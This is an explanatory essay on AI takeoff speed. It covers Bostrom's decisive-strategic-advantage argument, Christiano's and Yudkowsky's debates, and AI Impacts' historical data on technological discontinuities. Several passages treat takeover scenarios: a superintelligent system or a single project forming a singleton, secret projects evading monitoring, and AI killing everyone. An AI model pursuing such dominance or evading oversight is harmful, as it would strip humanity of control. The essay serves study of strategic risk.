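# Sudden, unexpected jumps in AI capability: when they would give one actor a decisive strategic advantage, and how coordination and communication could make that less likely

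## Bostrom's argument and the question of surprise

Since the first computers of the 1940s, researchers have expected machines to match humans one day in general intelligence, the ability to learn, reason and plan across many domains. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine better than any person at all such activities could design even better machines. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) took up Good's idea and asked whether the first project to reach that point could end up in control of the world.

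### Definitions

Bostrom uses *decisive strategic advantage* to mean a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. The size of the lead needed depends on what everyone else has. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today. The advantage must also belong to someone who can act on it. In *Superintelligence 7*, a post for her online reading group on Bostrom's book, Katja Grace (2014) observed that the copies of one AI program might together outproduce humanity without giving anyone such an advantage, if different parties controlled different copies. Later writers have used other terms for much the same idea, such as Leopold Aschenbrenner's "decisive economic and military advantage", which *Counter considerations on AI arms races*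 treats as equivalent.

An actor with such an advantage might not use it, but one who used it successfully could create a *singleton*. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it controls the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. Bostrom's concept is broader than world government and could include a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that spread everywhere and enforced itself. A singleton could end arms races. Bostrom also suggests that one set up in advance might distribute the benefits of a breakthrough more equally than one imposed by the winner of a race. But if a singleton goes bad, no other state is left to overtake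 it, intervene in it or take in its emigrants.

*Takeoff* is the transition from roughly human-level machine intelligence to intelligence far beyond the human level. *Superintelligence 6*, the reading group's post on chapter 4, summarises the book as saying that a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. The speed of takeoff measures only how long this transition takes, so it is independent of how soon human-level AI arrives, whether progress departs sharply from its earlier trend, and whether anyone expected it. A government could correctly forecast a fast takeoff, and a moderate one could go unnoticed outside the company where it was happening.

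### The argument of chapters 4 and 5

Chapter 4 of the book covers speed, and chapter 5 covers how speed affects the gap between competitors. The argument is roughly as follows.

1. The rate at which a system's intelligence improves equals the optimisation power applied to it divided by its recalcitrance.
2. Once a system reaches human level, people will put more effort into improving it, while its recalcitrance will probably hold steady or fall.
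3. At some point the system itself does most of the improving. Each gain in intelligence then adds to the effort behind the next gain, and the rate rises sharply.
4. The passage to superintelligence will therefore probably take somewhere between minutes and years.
5. In the historical cases that Bostrom considers, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next. If takeoff is short compared with that lead, the frontrunner pulls away before its rivals can catch up.
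6. A project that far ahead has a decisive strategic advantage, and it could use the advantage to form a singleton.

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter. At first this effort comes from programmers and engineers inside and outside the project, and later it also comes from the system itself. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort, and it is high when a lot of work produces little improvement. Bostrom's example of high recalcitrance is human organisation in general, where a vast effort raises humanity's total capacity by perhaps a couple of percent a year. Adding hardware to a program that already works meets much less resistance, because in the short term twice the money buys about twice the computers, which can run about twice as many copies.

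Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, put the model into algebra to criticise it. Intelligence I grows at a rate equal to optimisation power O divided by recalcitrance R, so dI/dt = O/R. If the system contributes αI to its own improvement, in proportion to its intelligence, while outside researchers contribute a fixed amount β and recalcitrance stays constant at k, then dI/dt = (αI + β)/k, and intelligence grows exponentially. When outside help is negligible, intelligence doubles about every 0.69 × k/α units of time, so halving recalcitrance halves the doubling time.

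Benthall then assumes that recalcitrance rises linearly with intelligence, as it might if the system made the easy discoveries first and had to search longer for each later one. The rate of improvement then levels off, and intelligence grows linearly instead of exploding. If recalcitrance grew only with the square root of intelligence, progress would keep accelerating, but more slowly than an exponential. Benthall's remark that Bostrom does not mention rising recalcitrance is not quite fair, since chapter 4 allows for a moderate rise and holds that a fast takeoff could still follow if optimisation power grew quickly enough. Still, the algebra shows that the speed of takeoff depends heavily on the relation between two quantities for which, as Benthall notes, Bostrom gives no units.

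Bostrom defines crossover as the point at which the system's own work becomes the main source of its improvement. *Superintelligence 6* illustrates how far an ordinary organisation is from it. If Google made its search engine 10% faster to use, and its employees spend about 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company would save 0.05% of its working time. Its next improvement would arrive 1.0005 times as fast, which is too little feedback to matter in practice. The same post expands Bostrom's reasoning into ten steps, several of them assumptions that the chapter leaves unstated, and expresses doubt that the argument as a whole holds. It describes one step as the most controversial, the claim that progress before crossover will either be explosive already or bring crossover close. Grace raised a related difficulty in the discussion of chapter 5. Before crossover, most of the system's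 improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast.

A faster takeoff widens the gap that a given head start creates between competitors. A leader might be six months ahead of its nearest rival. If takeoff lasts a week, the leader finishes more than five months before the rival begins. If it lasts thirty years, the rival trails by at most one-sixtieth of the takeoff's duration. Bostrom adds that even a rival that has already started its own takeoff may be hopelessly inferior when the leader finishes, because the steepest part of the curve comes last. The gap also depends on how readily ideas leak between projects, whether governments regulate or expropriate the leader, and whether staying ahead gets easier as the lead grows. But the argument depends mainly on speed, and critics of the book have read it that way. *Critique of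 Superintelligence Part 2* says that speed matters because a takeoff of hours or days would leave existing institutions and technologies effectively no time to impede or check the system.

Surprise plays a part in Bostrom's argument, although he does not list it as a premise. On fast takeoff he writes, "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost" (quoted in a reader's 2020 notes on *Superintelligence*). He thinks there may be no obvious milestone shortly before AI is achieved, so the field could look hopelessly lost until a breakthrough showed that only a few steps remained. In chapter 5 he says that states expecting an intelligence explosion might monitor the leading projects or take them over. A state taken by surprise could not do either. Large projects would be easy to monitor, but a small one that was secret from the outset would be hard to trace. Authorities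 might also fail to notice that an intelligence explosion was coming, for instance if firms and academics resisted the suggestion that their research was dangerous.

### Christiano and Caleiro

Grace's post on chapter 5, dated 28 October 2014, included a guest contribution from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later founded the Alignment Research Center. Christiano noted that new technologies have usually spread through the whole world, or in wartime through one country or coalition. He argued that a small group with a better technology will still do further research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless its advantage is large enough to make up for its size. It will also usually sell or lease the technology, which is worth more the more widely its owner can deploy it. Anyone who expects AI to confer a decisive strategic advantage must therefore explain why AI would be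 different. The main reason he found in Bostrom was a possible abrupt rise in productivity. Christiano thought the rise would have to be something like 10,000-fold for a team with a billion-dollar budget, which he considered conceivable but unlikely.

Diego Caleiro, another participant, replied that a project need not outproduce the world if it can overpower a well-chosen part of it, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, or steal wealth faster than the world economy grows. Christiano disagreed. He thought AI was better suited to production than to war, and that an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to begin stealing the world's resources without serious repercussions. He allowed that a sophisticated AI might do reasonably well in an all-out conflict in 2014, because the world was completely unprepared, but he would be surprised if this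 were still so by the time human-level AI looked plausible.

Christiano then described the path along Caleiro's lines that he considered most realistic, an abrupt change in how much different resources are worth. AI research capacity, for example, might go from a small part of the world's wealth to most of it. This would not matter much if it happened slowly, but if it happened fast, a company that owned a sliver of the world's resources could end up with most of them. This scenario is closely related to an abrupt change in capabilities, but Christiano noted that it also assumes the change is unanticipated, presumably because people who expected it would have bought into the resource beforehand. He thought such a change was not too likely, and believed that clearer communication and decision-making could make it substantially less likely.

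He closed by agreeing with Bostrom that there are several reasons to expect a decisive strategic advantage if AI capabilities rise very quickly, "especially if it came as a surprise to most of the world". Without that speed, AI looked to him much like other technologies.

Caleiro accepted this and restated it in two parts. If there is coordination and clear communication, an abrupt, transformative and harmful change is improbable. If someone rapidly obtains strategically relevant power, he said, swift changes in the importance of different resources probably came first. He thought the two of them disagreed more on this subject about how likely these conditions were to be met than about how such systems work. He suspected that their real disagreement was about evolution, a separate topic they had also touched on.

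Caleiro's restatement is easier to remember than Christiano's original, but it claims more. Christiano expects communication to reduce the chance of an abrupt change in the value of resources that most of the world has failed to anticipate. He does not say that it would prevent a technical jump. If a new training method multiplied an AI system's abilities overnight, widespread predictions of it would not make the jump smaller, but they would affect who had already invested, prepared defences or demanded a share of control. Caleiro also adds the word "coordination", which Christiano does not use. It suggests agreements between parties, but a single government or investor can improve its decision-making without any agreement. The two claims also differ in degree, since a probability can fall substantially and still be too high for comfort.

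Surprise plays a different role in each of Christiano's two paths to dominance. In the first, capabilities themselves change very fast. Surprise makes dominance more likely here, but his word "especially" allows for dominance without it. In the second, a small owner grows rich because its assets have suddenly become valuable. This path requires surprise, and it is the one his remark about communication refers to. His argument is a well-stated conjecture, made in a few paragraphs of a comment thread, with no model and no evidence beyond general economic reasoning.

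The sceptical half of the view has since become a common reply to Bostrom. Daniel Kokotajlo disputes it in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, an essay published by AI Impacts. He opens by paraphrasing an argument he has heard several times: jumps in technology are very rare, growth will spread across many projects through trade and theft, and coalitions will form to balance whoever is in front. His objection, stated in the title, is that dominance may not require a jump.

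### The questions that remain

The dispute between Bostrom and Christiano involves three questions, and answering one does not settle the others. The first is whether a jump in AI capability is likely, which is a question about the history of technology and how AI systems improve. The second is whether anyone would foresee it. The answer may differ for the developer's staff, its rivals, governments and the public, and a jump that insiders expect can still surprise everyone else. The third is whether a jump would be enough for dominance, given that other states have armies and can act together, and that the leader may prefer to sell its technology.

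Christiano's remark about communication suggests that people could make a surprise less likely, but Bostrom later gave a reason for caution. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) argues that openness about safety measures and goals is plausibly beneficial, while openness about source code, science and possibly capability could tighten the competition around the arrival of advanced AI. Developers in a tight race have less room for any safety method that slows them down. Publishing what a system can do might therefore prevent a surprise but also give the developer's rivals a reason to hurry.

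## What counts as a jump, and how often technologies have made one

Christiano's argument concerns a change that is both abrupt and unexpected, but neither he nor Caleiro said how to recognise one. Later writers tried to define such a change and found that people had been using the same words for different properties that often occur separately.

### Abrupt, fast and unanticipated

A change is abrupt if it departs sharply from the previous trend. It is fast if it takes little calendar time. It is unanticipated if a particular party did not expect it in time to respond, so the word means little unless the party is specified.

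A quantity that doubles every month for ten years grows fast but never abruptly, because anyone who plots it on a logarithmic scale can predict next month's value. The Egyptian pyramids brought an extremely abrupt change in building height, but a slow one. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that the tallest human structures took about seven thousand years to go from five metres to thirteen, and that five successive pyramids then raised the record to 146.5 metres. That rise took about a century, so a neighbouring kingdom would have had several generations to notice it.

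These properties affect dominance differently. A short takeoff favours the leader even if progress has been accelerating for decades, while Christiano's path to dominance, through a change in the value of resources, depends on who expected that change. Abruptness affects dominance less directly, mainly by surprising people who forecast by extending trends, but it is the easiest of the three to measure in historical records.

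*Superintelligence* and much of the writing after it discuss how fast AI will progress, while Christiano's later work is mostly about how abrupt that progress will be. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* calls his position "continuous, but fast" and illustrates it with the growth of the world economy over the last ten thousand years, which roughly fits a hyperbola. The Industrial Revolution looks sudden on a scale of millennia, but it fits that curve. Christiano expects AI to continue this growth at a faster rate. He thinks AI that makes the world economy grow by 50% a year will arrive before AI powerful enough to double it in a year, probably some years before. Someone can therefore deny that AI will jump and still expect it to transform the world faster than most institutions could cope with.

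### Years of past progress

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020), by Grace and three colleagues, measures a jump by how many years early the progress arrived. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new invention has now taken it to 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so this is a 95-year jump.

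If a measure has been rising steadily by r units a year and then goes from y₀ to y₁ in t years, the size of the jump in years is (y₁ − y₀)/r − t. For a trend that grows exponentially at rate g, it is (ln y₁ − ln y₀)/g − t. The researchers call a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of at least 100 years large. They call a jump robust if they judge that the earlier trend was clear enough to put the new point well outside any plausible continuation of it.

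The size of a jump depends on which trend one assumes. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. AI Impacts had no long series for ships in general, so it used the Royal Navy's largest warships instead. If their size is assumed to follow an exponential trend, the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years early. But the warships' growth was closer to a hyperbola, on which each doubling takes half as long as the last and size would become infinite in the late 1860s. Against that curve, the ship was only 11 to 13 years early. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size*, using the hyperbola also removes every jump of more than ten years in the warships' own record, eleven in tonnage and six in displacement.

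It is hard to say which curve is right. The hyperbola describes the past better, but it failed as a forecast, since by many measures nobody built a larger ship for some forty years. The hyperbola also limits how big a jump can be. As Grace points out, the *Great Eastern* appeared only 11 to 13 years before the date when the curve becomes infinite, so no ship built that year could have been much further ahead of the curve.

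The size of a jump also depends on the measure chosen. In *Discontinuous Progress*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere used the ship's length, which was not quite twice that of its predecessors, and got a jump of about 40 years. The measure matters even more for the first transatlantic telegraph cable, also of 1858, which sent a 98-word message in 16 hours when the fastest ships took more than a week. The cable was a jump of 2,085 years for a 140-character message, but no progress for a document of more than about 1,400 words, which a ship would have delivered sooner.

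Researchers can also redraw a trend once they know how it continued. AI Impacts (2019) acknowledges that the best guess about a trend changes over time, as when several surprisingly quick years begin to look like a new, faster mode of growth. Some critics conclude that measuring abruptness has little bearing on risk. They argue that a determined researcher with enough archives and candidate measures can make almost anything look smooth, and that what matters is whether other large groups had time to adjust. Shipbuilding may have advanced gradually in Britain and still have reached Tokugawa Japan all at once. The *Great Eastern* gives the critics some support. But they are objecting to abruptness as a substitute for surprise, and it is still worth measuring for anyone who wants to know how far to trust an extrapolation.

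### Continuity in inputs

A trend in capability can be measured against inputs such as computation instead of time. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI. The plan is based partly on an assumption called approximate continuity, which is that general AI capabilities will scale fairly smoothly and predictably with computation, data and research effort, without large jumps relative to these inputs. The paper makes no such assumption about progress over calendar time.

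The difference matters most if AI systems take over AI research, because research effort might then multiply within months. Capabilities would rise sharply over calendar time but stay on trend relative to effort, and Shah and colleagues would count this as continuous. They would count it as a jump if capabilities accelerated drastically relative to the inputs. They can also tolerate some sudden improvements, as long as these are rare, confined to narrow abilities, and too small to take a system from complete failure at a task to reliable success in one step.

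This definition suits a developer, which knows how much computation and effort it is putting into its next system and can prepare its tests and safeguards accordingly. Shah and colleagues expect AI to do much of the preparation too, so safety work would speed up along with everything else. But a rival company or a foreign government usually cannot see these inputs, so progress that is continuous by DeepMind's definition could be abrupt and surprising to everyone outside the company.

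Measuring jumps in years of past progress is also misleading in a field that already moves quickly. If a measure grows by 0.1% a year, a sudden doubling is a jump of nearly 700 years, but if it grows by 40% a year, the same doubling is a jump of about two. Shah and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used in the largest AI training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024. At that rate, a project that used a thousand times the previous record would be only five years early, which AI Impacts would not class as even a moderate jump. Bostrom's historical leads lasted from a few months to a few years, so a jump too small to count in the AI Impacts study could still put one developer further ahead than any of those leads did.

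### Ten large jumps

The AI Impacts team looked for technologies that might have jumped, using their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from the public, including replies to a bounty. They chose measures for which they could find data, estimated the rate of progress up to each data point, and calculated how much earlier the next point came than that rate implied. They generally treated the earlier trend as linear or exponential, according to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. They examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from book production to particle accelerators.

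They found 88 jumps of at least ten years, and 63 separate events had caused them. Ten of these events produced a jump that was both robust and larger than a century on at least one measure. The other 53 were smaller or less certain. Five caused robust jumps of between 10 and 100 years, and 48 departed from the best-guess trend by at least ten years, often by more than a hundred, but the earlier trend was too unclear for the departure to be remarkable. The ten large, robust cases are these:

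| Year | Event | Measure | Size of jump in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| 1858 | *Great Eastern* | Ship size | about 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
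| 1918 | Paris Gun | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| 1945 | Atomic bomb | Explosive energy for a given weight | about 7,000 |
| 1957 | Intercontinental ballistic missile | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| 1987 | YBCO, a ceramic superconductor | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

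The researchers warn that the data probably contain many minor errors, and Grace expects only the broad outlines to hold up under closer study. The events also have little in common. The Paris Gun, a German artillery piece of the First World War, fired shells 25 miles high, while the previous known record was about one mile. It was inaccurate, carried a small payload and wore out its barrels, and Grace suggests that such a gun might have been feasible for some time before anyone wanted one. As far as she can tell, the *Great Eastern* existed because Brunel thought it would be a good idea. Much of the delay before the second telegraph cable came from a lack of support, and the businessman Cyrus Field may have brought the cable forward by years. In these cases, the jump happened partly because someone was willing to pay for something extreme.

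The transatlantic flight came about differently. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but none could compete for the fastest Atlantic crossing until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner in 1909, so with enough range it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships' trend. Because aeroplanes lacked that range until 1919, sixteen years of steady improvement in speed entered the record all at once.

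*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* argues more generally that technologies usually improve gradually. Most combine many small innovations and work tolerably without some of them, so if people can do something well after a year's work, they can usually do it slightly less well after nine-tenths of a year. Guns improved in this way from the arquebus to the rifle. The essay predicts exceptions in two situations. One is when few people are working on a problem, as with powered flight before the Wright brothers, so one team can make several breakthroughs before anyone else makes one. The other is when the parts are useless until all of them are in place, as with the atomic bomb.

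Jumps were also more common in product features than in product performance. AI Impacts distinguished features, such as a ship's size, from measures of performance, which are closer to the purpose of the whole effort, such as the amount of cotton that one person can gin in a day. Thirteen of the 16 features showed a jump of at least ten years, but only two of the six performance measures did, and neither jump was large. The sample is small, but the pattern makes sense because an engineer can push one feature to an extreme by sacrificing the others. The *Great Eastern*, for example, apparently never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years. A jump on a single test of AI would therefore be weaker evidence of a shift in power than a jump in what AI systems can usefully do overall.

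Several famous advances produced no jump of even ten years on the measures the team examined. Deaths from syphilis in the United States did not fall abruptly after penicillin. Particle accelerators and telecommunications improved without such a jump, as did chess programs between 1984 and 2018.

### From the record to a probability

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one large, robust jump. The researchers went looking for jumps, so their sample contains far more promising candidates than an ordinary list of technologies would, and 32% is not the chance that a technology chosen at random will make one. They describe the result as a loose upper bound on the frequency in similar trends. However, they examined some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps that could raise the figure.

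The trends behind the 32% figure also cover long periods, in some cases thousands of years. On average, each trend had about one large, robust jump per thousand years, and only 1.4% of new data points brought one. These figures help explain why AI Impacts can find big jumps in a third of its trends and still write, in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, of an "extremely low base rate for all technologies". That page finds none of the arguments for a higher probability in AI convincing, though it treats the question as open.

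Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors had presumably not been thinking about jumps, and judged each mostly from its encyclopedia entry. He thought 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the jumps (24% of the 50 technologies) big. If a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter tests, then 4 of the 50, or 8%, had a large and robust jump. He rounded this to about 10%, and put the chance at about 1% a year for a technology that jumps at all. For AI he raised the figures to 30% and 2% a year, but admitted he had no principled method for this.

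His sample is better than AI Impacts' for estimating how often jumps happen, but his measurements are worse because they are one person's quick impressions. He acknowledged that someone with an interest in jumps may see too many of them. Some of his categories are also very broad. Aviation, for example, has hundreds of possible measures, and a jump in one may not matter to the rest.

One critic accepted 24% as a reasonable chance that a field will see a big jump at some point in its history, but replied that the dispute about AI concerns a jump around the time when systems first reach roughly human-level intelligence. The chance of a jump in that period is much lower. If a 24% chance were spread evenly over a century, any given decade would get about 2.4%. The critic therefore saw no conflict between 24% for the whole history and 5% or less for the period that matters. The reply depends on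 human level being an ordinary point on the curve of AI progress. Someone who thinks that general intelligence appears only when a last missing component is in place would expect the probability to be concentrated around human level.

Shah and colleagues also argue that jumps should be rarer in AI than in a typical technology because so much money and labour goes into it. When thousands of researchers work on one goal, they split it into many smaller problems. If progress requires solving all of these, a breakthrough on one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If the solutions can substitute for one another, overall progress is the sum of many partly independent contributions, which varies less than its parts. Researchers also tend to make the easy discoveries first. Shah and colleagues treat the rarity of jumps in the AI Impacts study as a check on this argument, but they concede that it could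 fail if a change of paradigm were large enough. The atomic bomb counts against their argument, since the Manhattan Project was one of the largest research efforts in history and produced the largest jump in the table.

### Who expected the missile, the superconductor and the bomb

The first successful test of an intercontinental missile, the Soviet R-7 in August 1957, cut the minimum time for delivering a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to about 24 minutes. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* puts the R-7 around 500 years ahead of the earlier trend, and no less than 100. The lower limit holds because a ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown stone, so it can go far only by going fast. If the R-7 had been less than 100 years ahead, its horizontal speed would have been under 2,314 knots and it would have come down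 within 300 kilometres.

Grace infers that an observer could plausibly have predicted this jump. Rockets were improving faster than aeroplanes, and the first rocket with enough range to cross the Atlantic was bound to do so many times faster than any aeroplane. Some people did expect it. The encyclopedia article *Intercontinental ballistic missile* quotes the American general Hap Arnold, who wrote in 1943 of a projectile too fast to hear that could destroy Washington, and it dates the start of American research on such missiles to 1946. The specialists' forecasts did little to prepare the American public, which was badly shaken when the Soviet Union used a rocket of the same type to launch the satellite Sputnik in October 1957.

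Neither past trends nor theory predicted YBCO (yttrium barium copper oxide). A superconductor carries electricity without resistance below a certain temperature, and the highest known such temperature had risen by about 0.41 kelvin a year since 1911. Physicists thought the standard theory, from 1957, ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at 35 kelvin, and in 1987 YBCO did so at 93. That 58-kelvin increase took one year instead of the roughly 141 it would have taken at the old rate. The record then rose by about 5.7 kelvin a year, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*.

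The 1986 material surprised theorists more than YBCO did, though its temperature was not far above the trend. It also gave specialists about a year's notice that this family of ceramics was worth searching. YBCO's discoverers soon lost the record, when another ceramic reached 105 kelvin before the end of 1987. A jump can be large and contrary to accepted theory and still give its makers hardly any lead, if others can quickly pursue the same approach.

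The atomic bomb was a far larger jump. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives had gone from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice its power, which is two doublings. The bomb of 1945 was some 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, about eleven doublings more. At the earlier rate of one doubling every 500 years, that would have taken 5,500 years. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more exact data and estimates about 7,000 years, or more than 3,000 using other trends. By 1960, the best weapons were five million times as powerful as TNT (Grace 2015, *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*).

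There was no clear jump in cost. AI Impacts estimates that, in 2014 dollars, each additional early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, or $111,000 with a share of the development costs, while TNT cost around $10,400 a ton. The comparison is rough, partly because the TNT figure leaves out the cost of the rest of a conventional bomb. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* reaches a similar conclusion about wartime costs. But it estimates that by 1950 nuclear weapons were ten times cheaper than firebombing for the same number of deaths, so on this measure the advantage took several years to develop.

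Extrapolating from the history of explosives would not have predicted the atomic bomb, but there was some warning from physics. By the early twentieth century scientists knew that atoms held vastly more energy than chemical reactions released, and H. G. Wells put atomic bombs in a novel in 1914. Nobody yet knew how to release the energy. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard, irritated by a newspaper report that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the prospect as "moonshine", thought of a nuclear chain reaction. He patented the idea and in 1936 assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, although he did not yet know of an element that would sustain the reaction.

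In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence in Berlin that uranium atoms could split, and they published it the next month. After that, physicists in every major power could see that a bomb might be possible. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt, written largely by Leo Szilard, which warned of extremely powerful bombs but suggested that they might be too heavy for an aircraft. In March 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, calculated that about a kilogram of a rare form of uranium might be enough for a bomb. Their figure was too low, but it convinced the British government that a bomb small enough for an aircraft was worth pursuing.

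American and British physicists had by then begun to withhold their results. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on fission had disappeared from Western journals, concluded that the Americans were working on a weapon, and wrote to tell Stalin. Spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, later supplied the details. Harry Truman, by contrast, knew almost nothing of the project as vice-president and received his first full briefing on 25 April 1945, nearly two weeks after he became president. Stalin already knew about the project when Truman told him in July that the United States had a powerful new weapon. Most of the world first heard of the weapon on 6 August 1945, the day it was used on Hiroshima. German physicists, who had considered a bomb themselves and thought it out of reach during the war, at first refused to believe the news.

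The secrecy worked better against the public, and even the American vice-president, than against the Soviet Union, the rival that most wanted to know. But knowing in advance did not allow the Soviet Union to respond in time. Stalin had Flyorov's warning three years before Hiroshima, but his country was fighting for survival and short of uranium, and it did not test its own bomb until August 1949.

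## Arguments that AI could advance in one large step

Large jumps have been rare in the history of technology, so anyone who expects one in AI needs a reason to think AI is different. Besides the possibility that AI systems will improve themselves, the usual reasons concern the evolution of the human brain, a missing insight, thresholds in usefulness, unused computers and data, and the ease of copying software.

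People who debate these arguments mainly disagree about how much effect weaker AI systems will have before a very powerful one arrives. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that somebody will build a slightly worse version of an extremely intelligent AI first, because the worse version is easier to make. He expected this version to transform the world already, producing almost as much economic growth and military capability as the later one. To make the claim testable, he predicted that world output would double over some four-year period (growth of about 19% a year) before it first doubled within a single year.

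His main opponent is Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had debated much the same question with the economist Robin Hanson in 2008. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano's essay revisited some of Hanson's arguments and added new ones. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay in writing. Yudkowsky accepted that any powerful system will have precursors, but argued that a precursor with 95% of the technology might have less than 10% of the effect. He noted that the first nuclear reactor was almost critical an hour before it became critical, and that the Wright brothers had earlier prototypes, but not ones that flew more slowly. He expected the world economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until a superintelligent AI killed everyone, without a boom first.

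### Humans and other apes

Humans and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago, a short time for evolution, and their brains have much in common. Yet only humans build nuclear power stations. If a small change in brain design made that difference, a small change in the design of an AI system might make a similar one. A related argument is that if larger brains explain most of the human advantage, adding hardware might improve an AI system far more than the added cost would suggest.

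Christiano replies that natural selection did not favour chimpanzees for their ability to do science or accumulate culture, so simple changes that would have made them much better at both could go unused for a long time. AI developers want useful systems, so they should adopt simple changes that help as they find them. AI Impacts infers that someone who selected for human-like success could probably produce chimpanzee-sized brains with abilities somewhat below ours. Humans may also owe their success more to language, which lets a group share its inventions, than to individual brainpower. As for brain size, if extra hardware brought outsized gains, developers would already be using enormous amounts of it by the time their systems approached human level.

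Yudkowsky's most frequent example is the evolution of humans from apes. Early humans needed brains for chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, and much the same brains later proved capable of nuclear physics. He infers that some small change in design must open up many domains at once, regardless of which abilities selection favoured. He thinks Christiano has shown only that AI might develop differently, and then assumes without argument that smooth progress is the default.

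*Continuing the takeoffs debate* argues that Christiano's reply depends on two assumptions. The first is that simple changes were available that would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and the second is that AI developers continually pursue all the simple, powerful changes available to them. The essay gives these probabilities of 50% and 30%. One reason for doubting the first is that culture may be nearly useless until other skills reach a certain level. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, the skill passes through about ten learners before someone gets it wrong. At 95% it passes through about twenty, so a small gain in accuracy doubles the time a discovery has to spread and improve. The reason for doubting the second is that most AI researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised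 an early kind in their book *Perceptrons*.

The ape argument shows that a small change can have a vast effect, but not that AI developers will find one before they have built many useful systems that generalise less well. Language models make this gap more important. Yudkowsky described GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as less deeply general than a chimpanzee but able to handle a much wider range of text problems than any animal. Evolution left no creature of that kind between chimpanzees and humans. He also accepted that gradient descent, which trains a neural network through many small adjustments, may pass through more intermediate stages than evolution did, at least for systems built like GPT-3.

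### A missing insight

If general intelligence depends on one simple idea, researchers might find it all at once. A simple invention takes few steps to discover, and if it is also very valuable, each step should bring a lot of progress. Some people who think intelligence is simple point out that evolution produced it fairly quickly. Others suspect that a large class of intellectual work requires little beyond the mental moves needed to play Go. Bostrom argued that if programmers go long enough without finding one necessary insight, AI could go from below human level to far above it when they find it.

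AI Impacts answers that societies have invented many simple things but jumps have been rare, so simplicity alone does not make a jump likely. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* finds it grossly implausible that a single insight could be enough for something as complex and many-sided as human intelligence. Christiano adds that researchers have almost always discovered key insights long before they were needed, or in a weak form that took years to improve. Leading projects already use the tricks that are easy to find, so they are less likely than a beginner's project to improve suddenly when someone mentions the right one.

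Yudkowsky's counterexample was AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which he said broke the trend in Go performance despite adding little to earlier AI technology. Christiano thought the jump was worth only a few years of progress, and attributed it to a large laboratory entering a field where individual programmers had set the previous records. He did not expect this to happen with general AI, because by then companies would be spending so much that nobody could pull ahead merely by taking the problem seriously. His view would move towards Yudkowsky's if research spending rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

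Yudkowsky replied that a field can be well funded and still neglect the approach that matters. Companies were investing billions in better software when AlphaGo appeared, but no other team with about 15 people and that much computing power was building a similar system. Somebody might likewise spend $1 billion on the right path to general AI before anyone else had spent $100 million on it. This exposes a weakness in the claim that crowded fields progress smoothly, because one can always define the field more narrowly after a surprise, so that the winner counts as having worked alone. Christiano partly answers this by arguing that new technologies usually start out worse than what they replace, and that in an important field people notice and invest before the new one overtakes the old. Observers can then plot the progress of both and estimate when the new one will overtake the old, so even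 a change of method need not come as a surprise.

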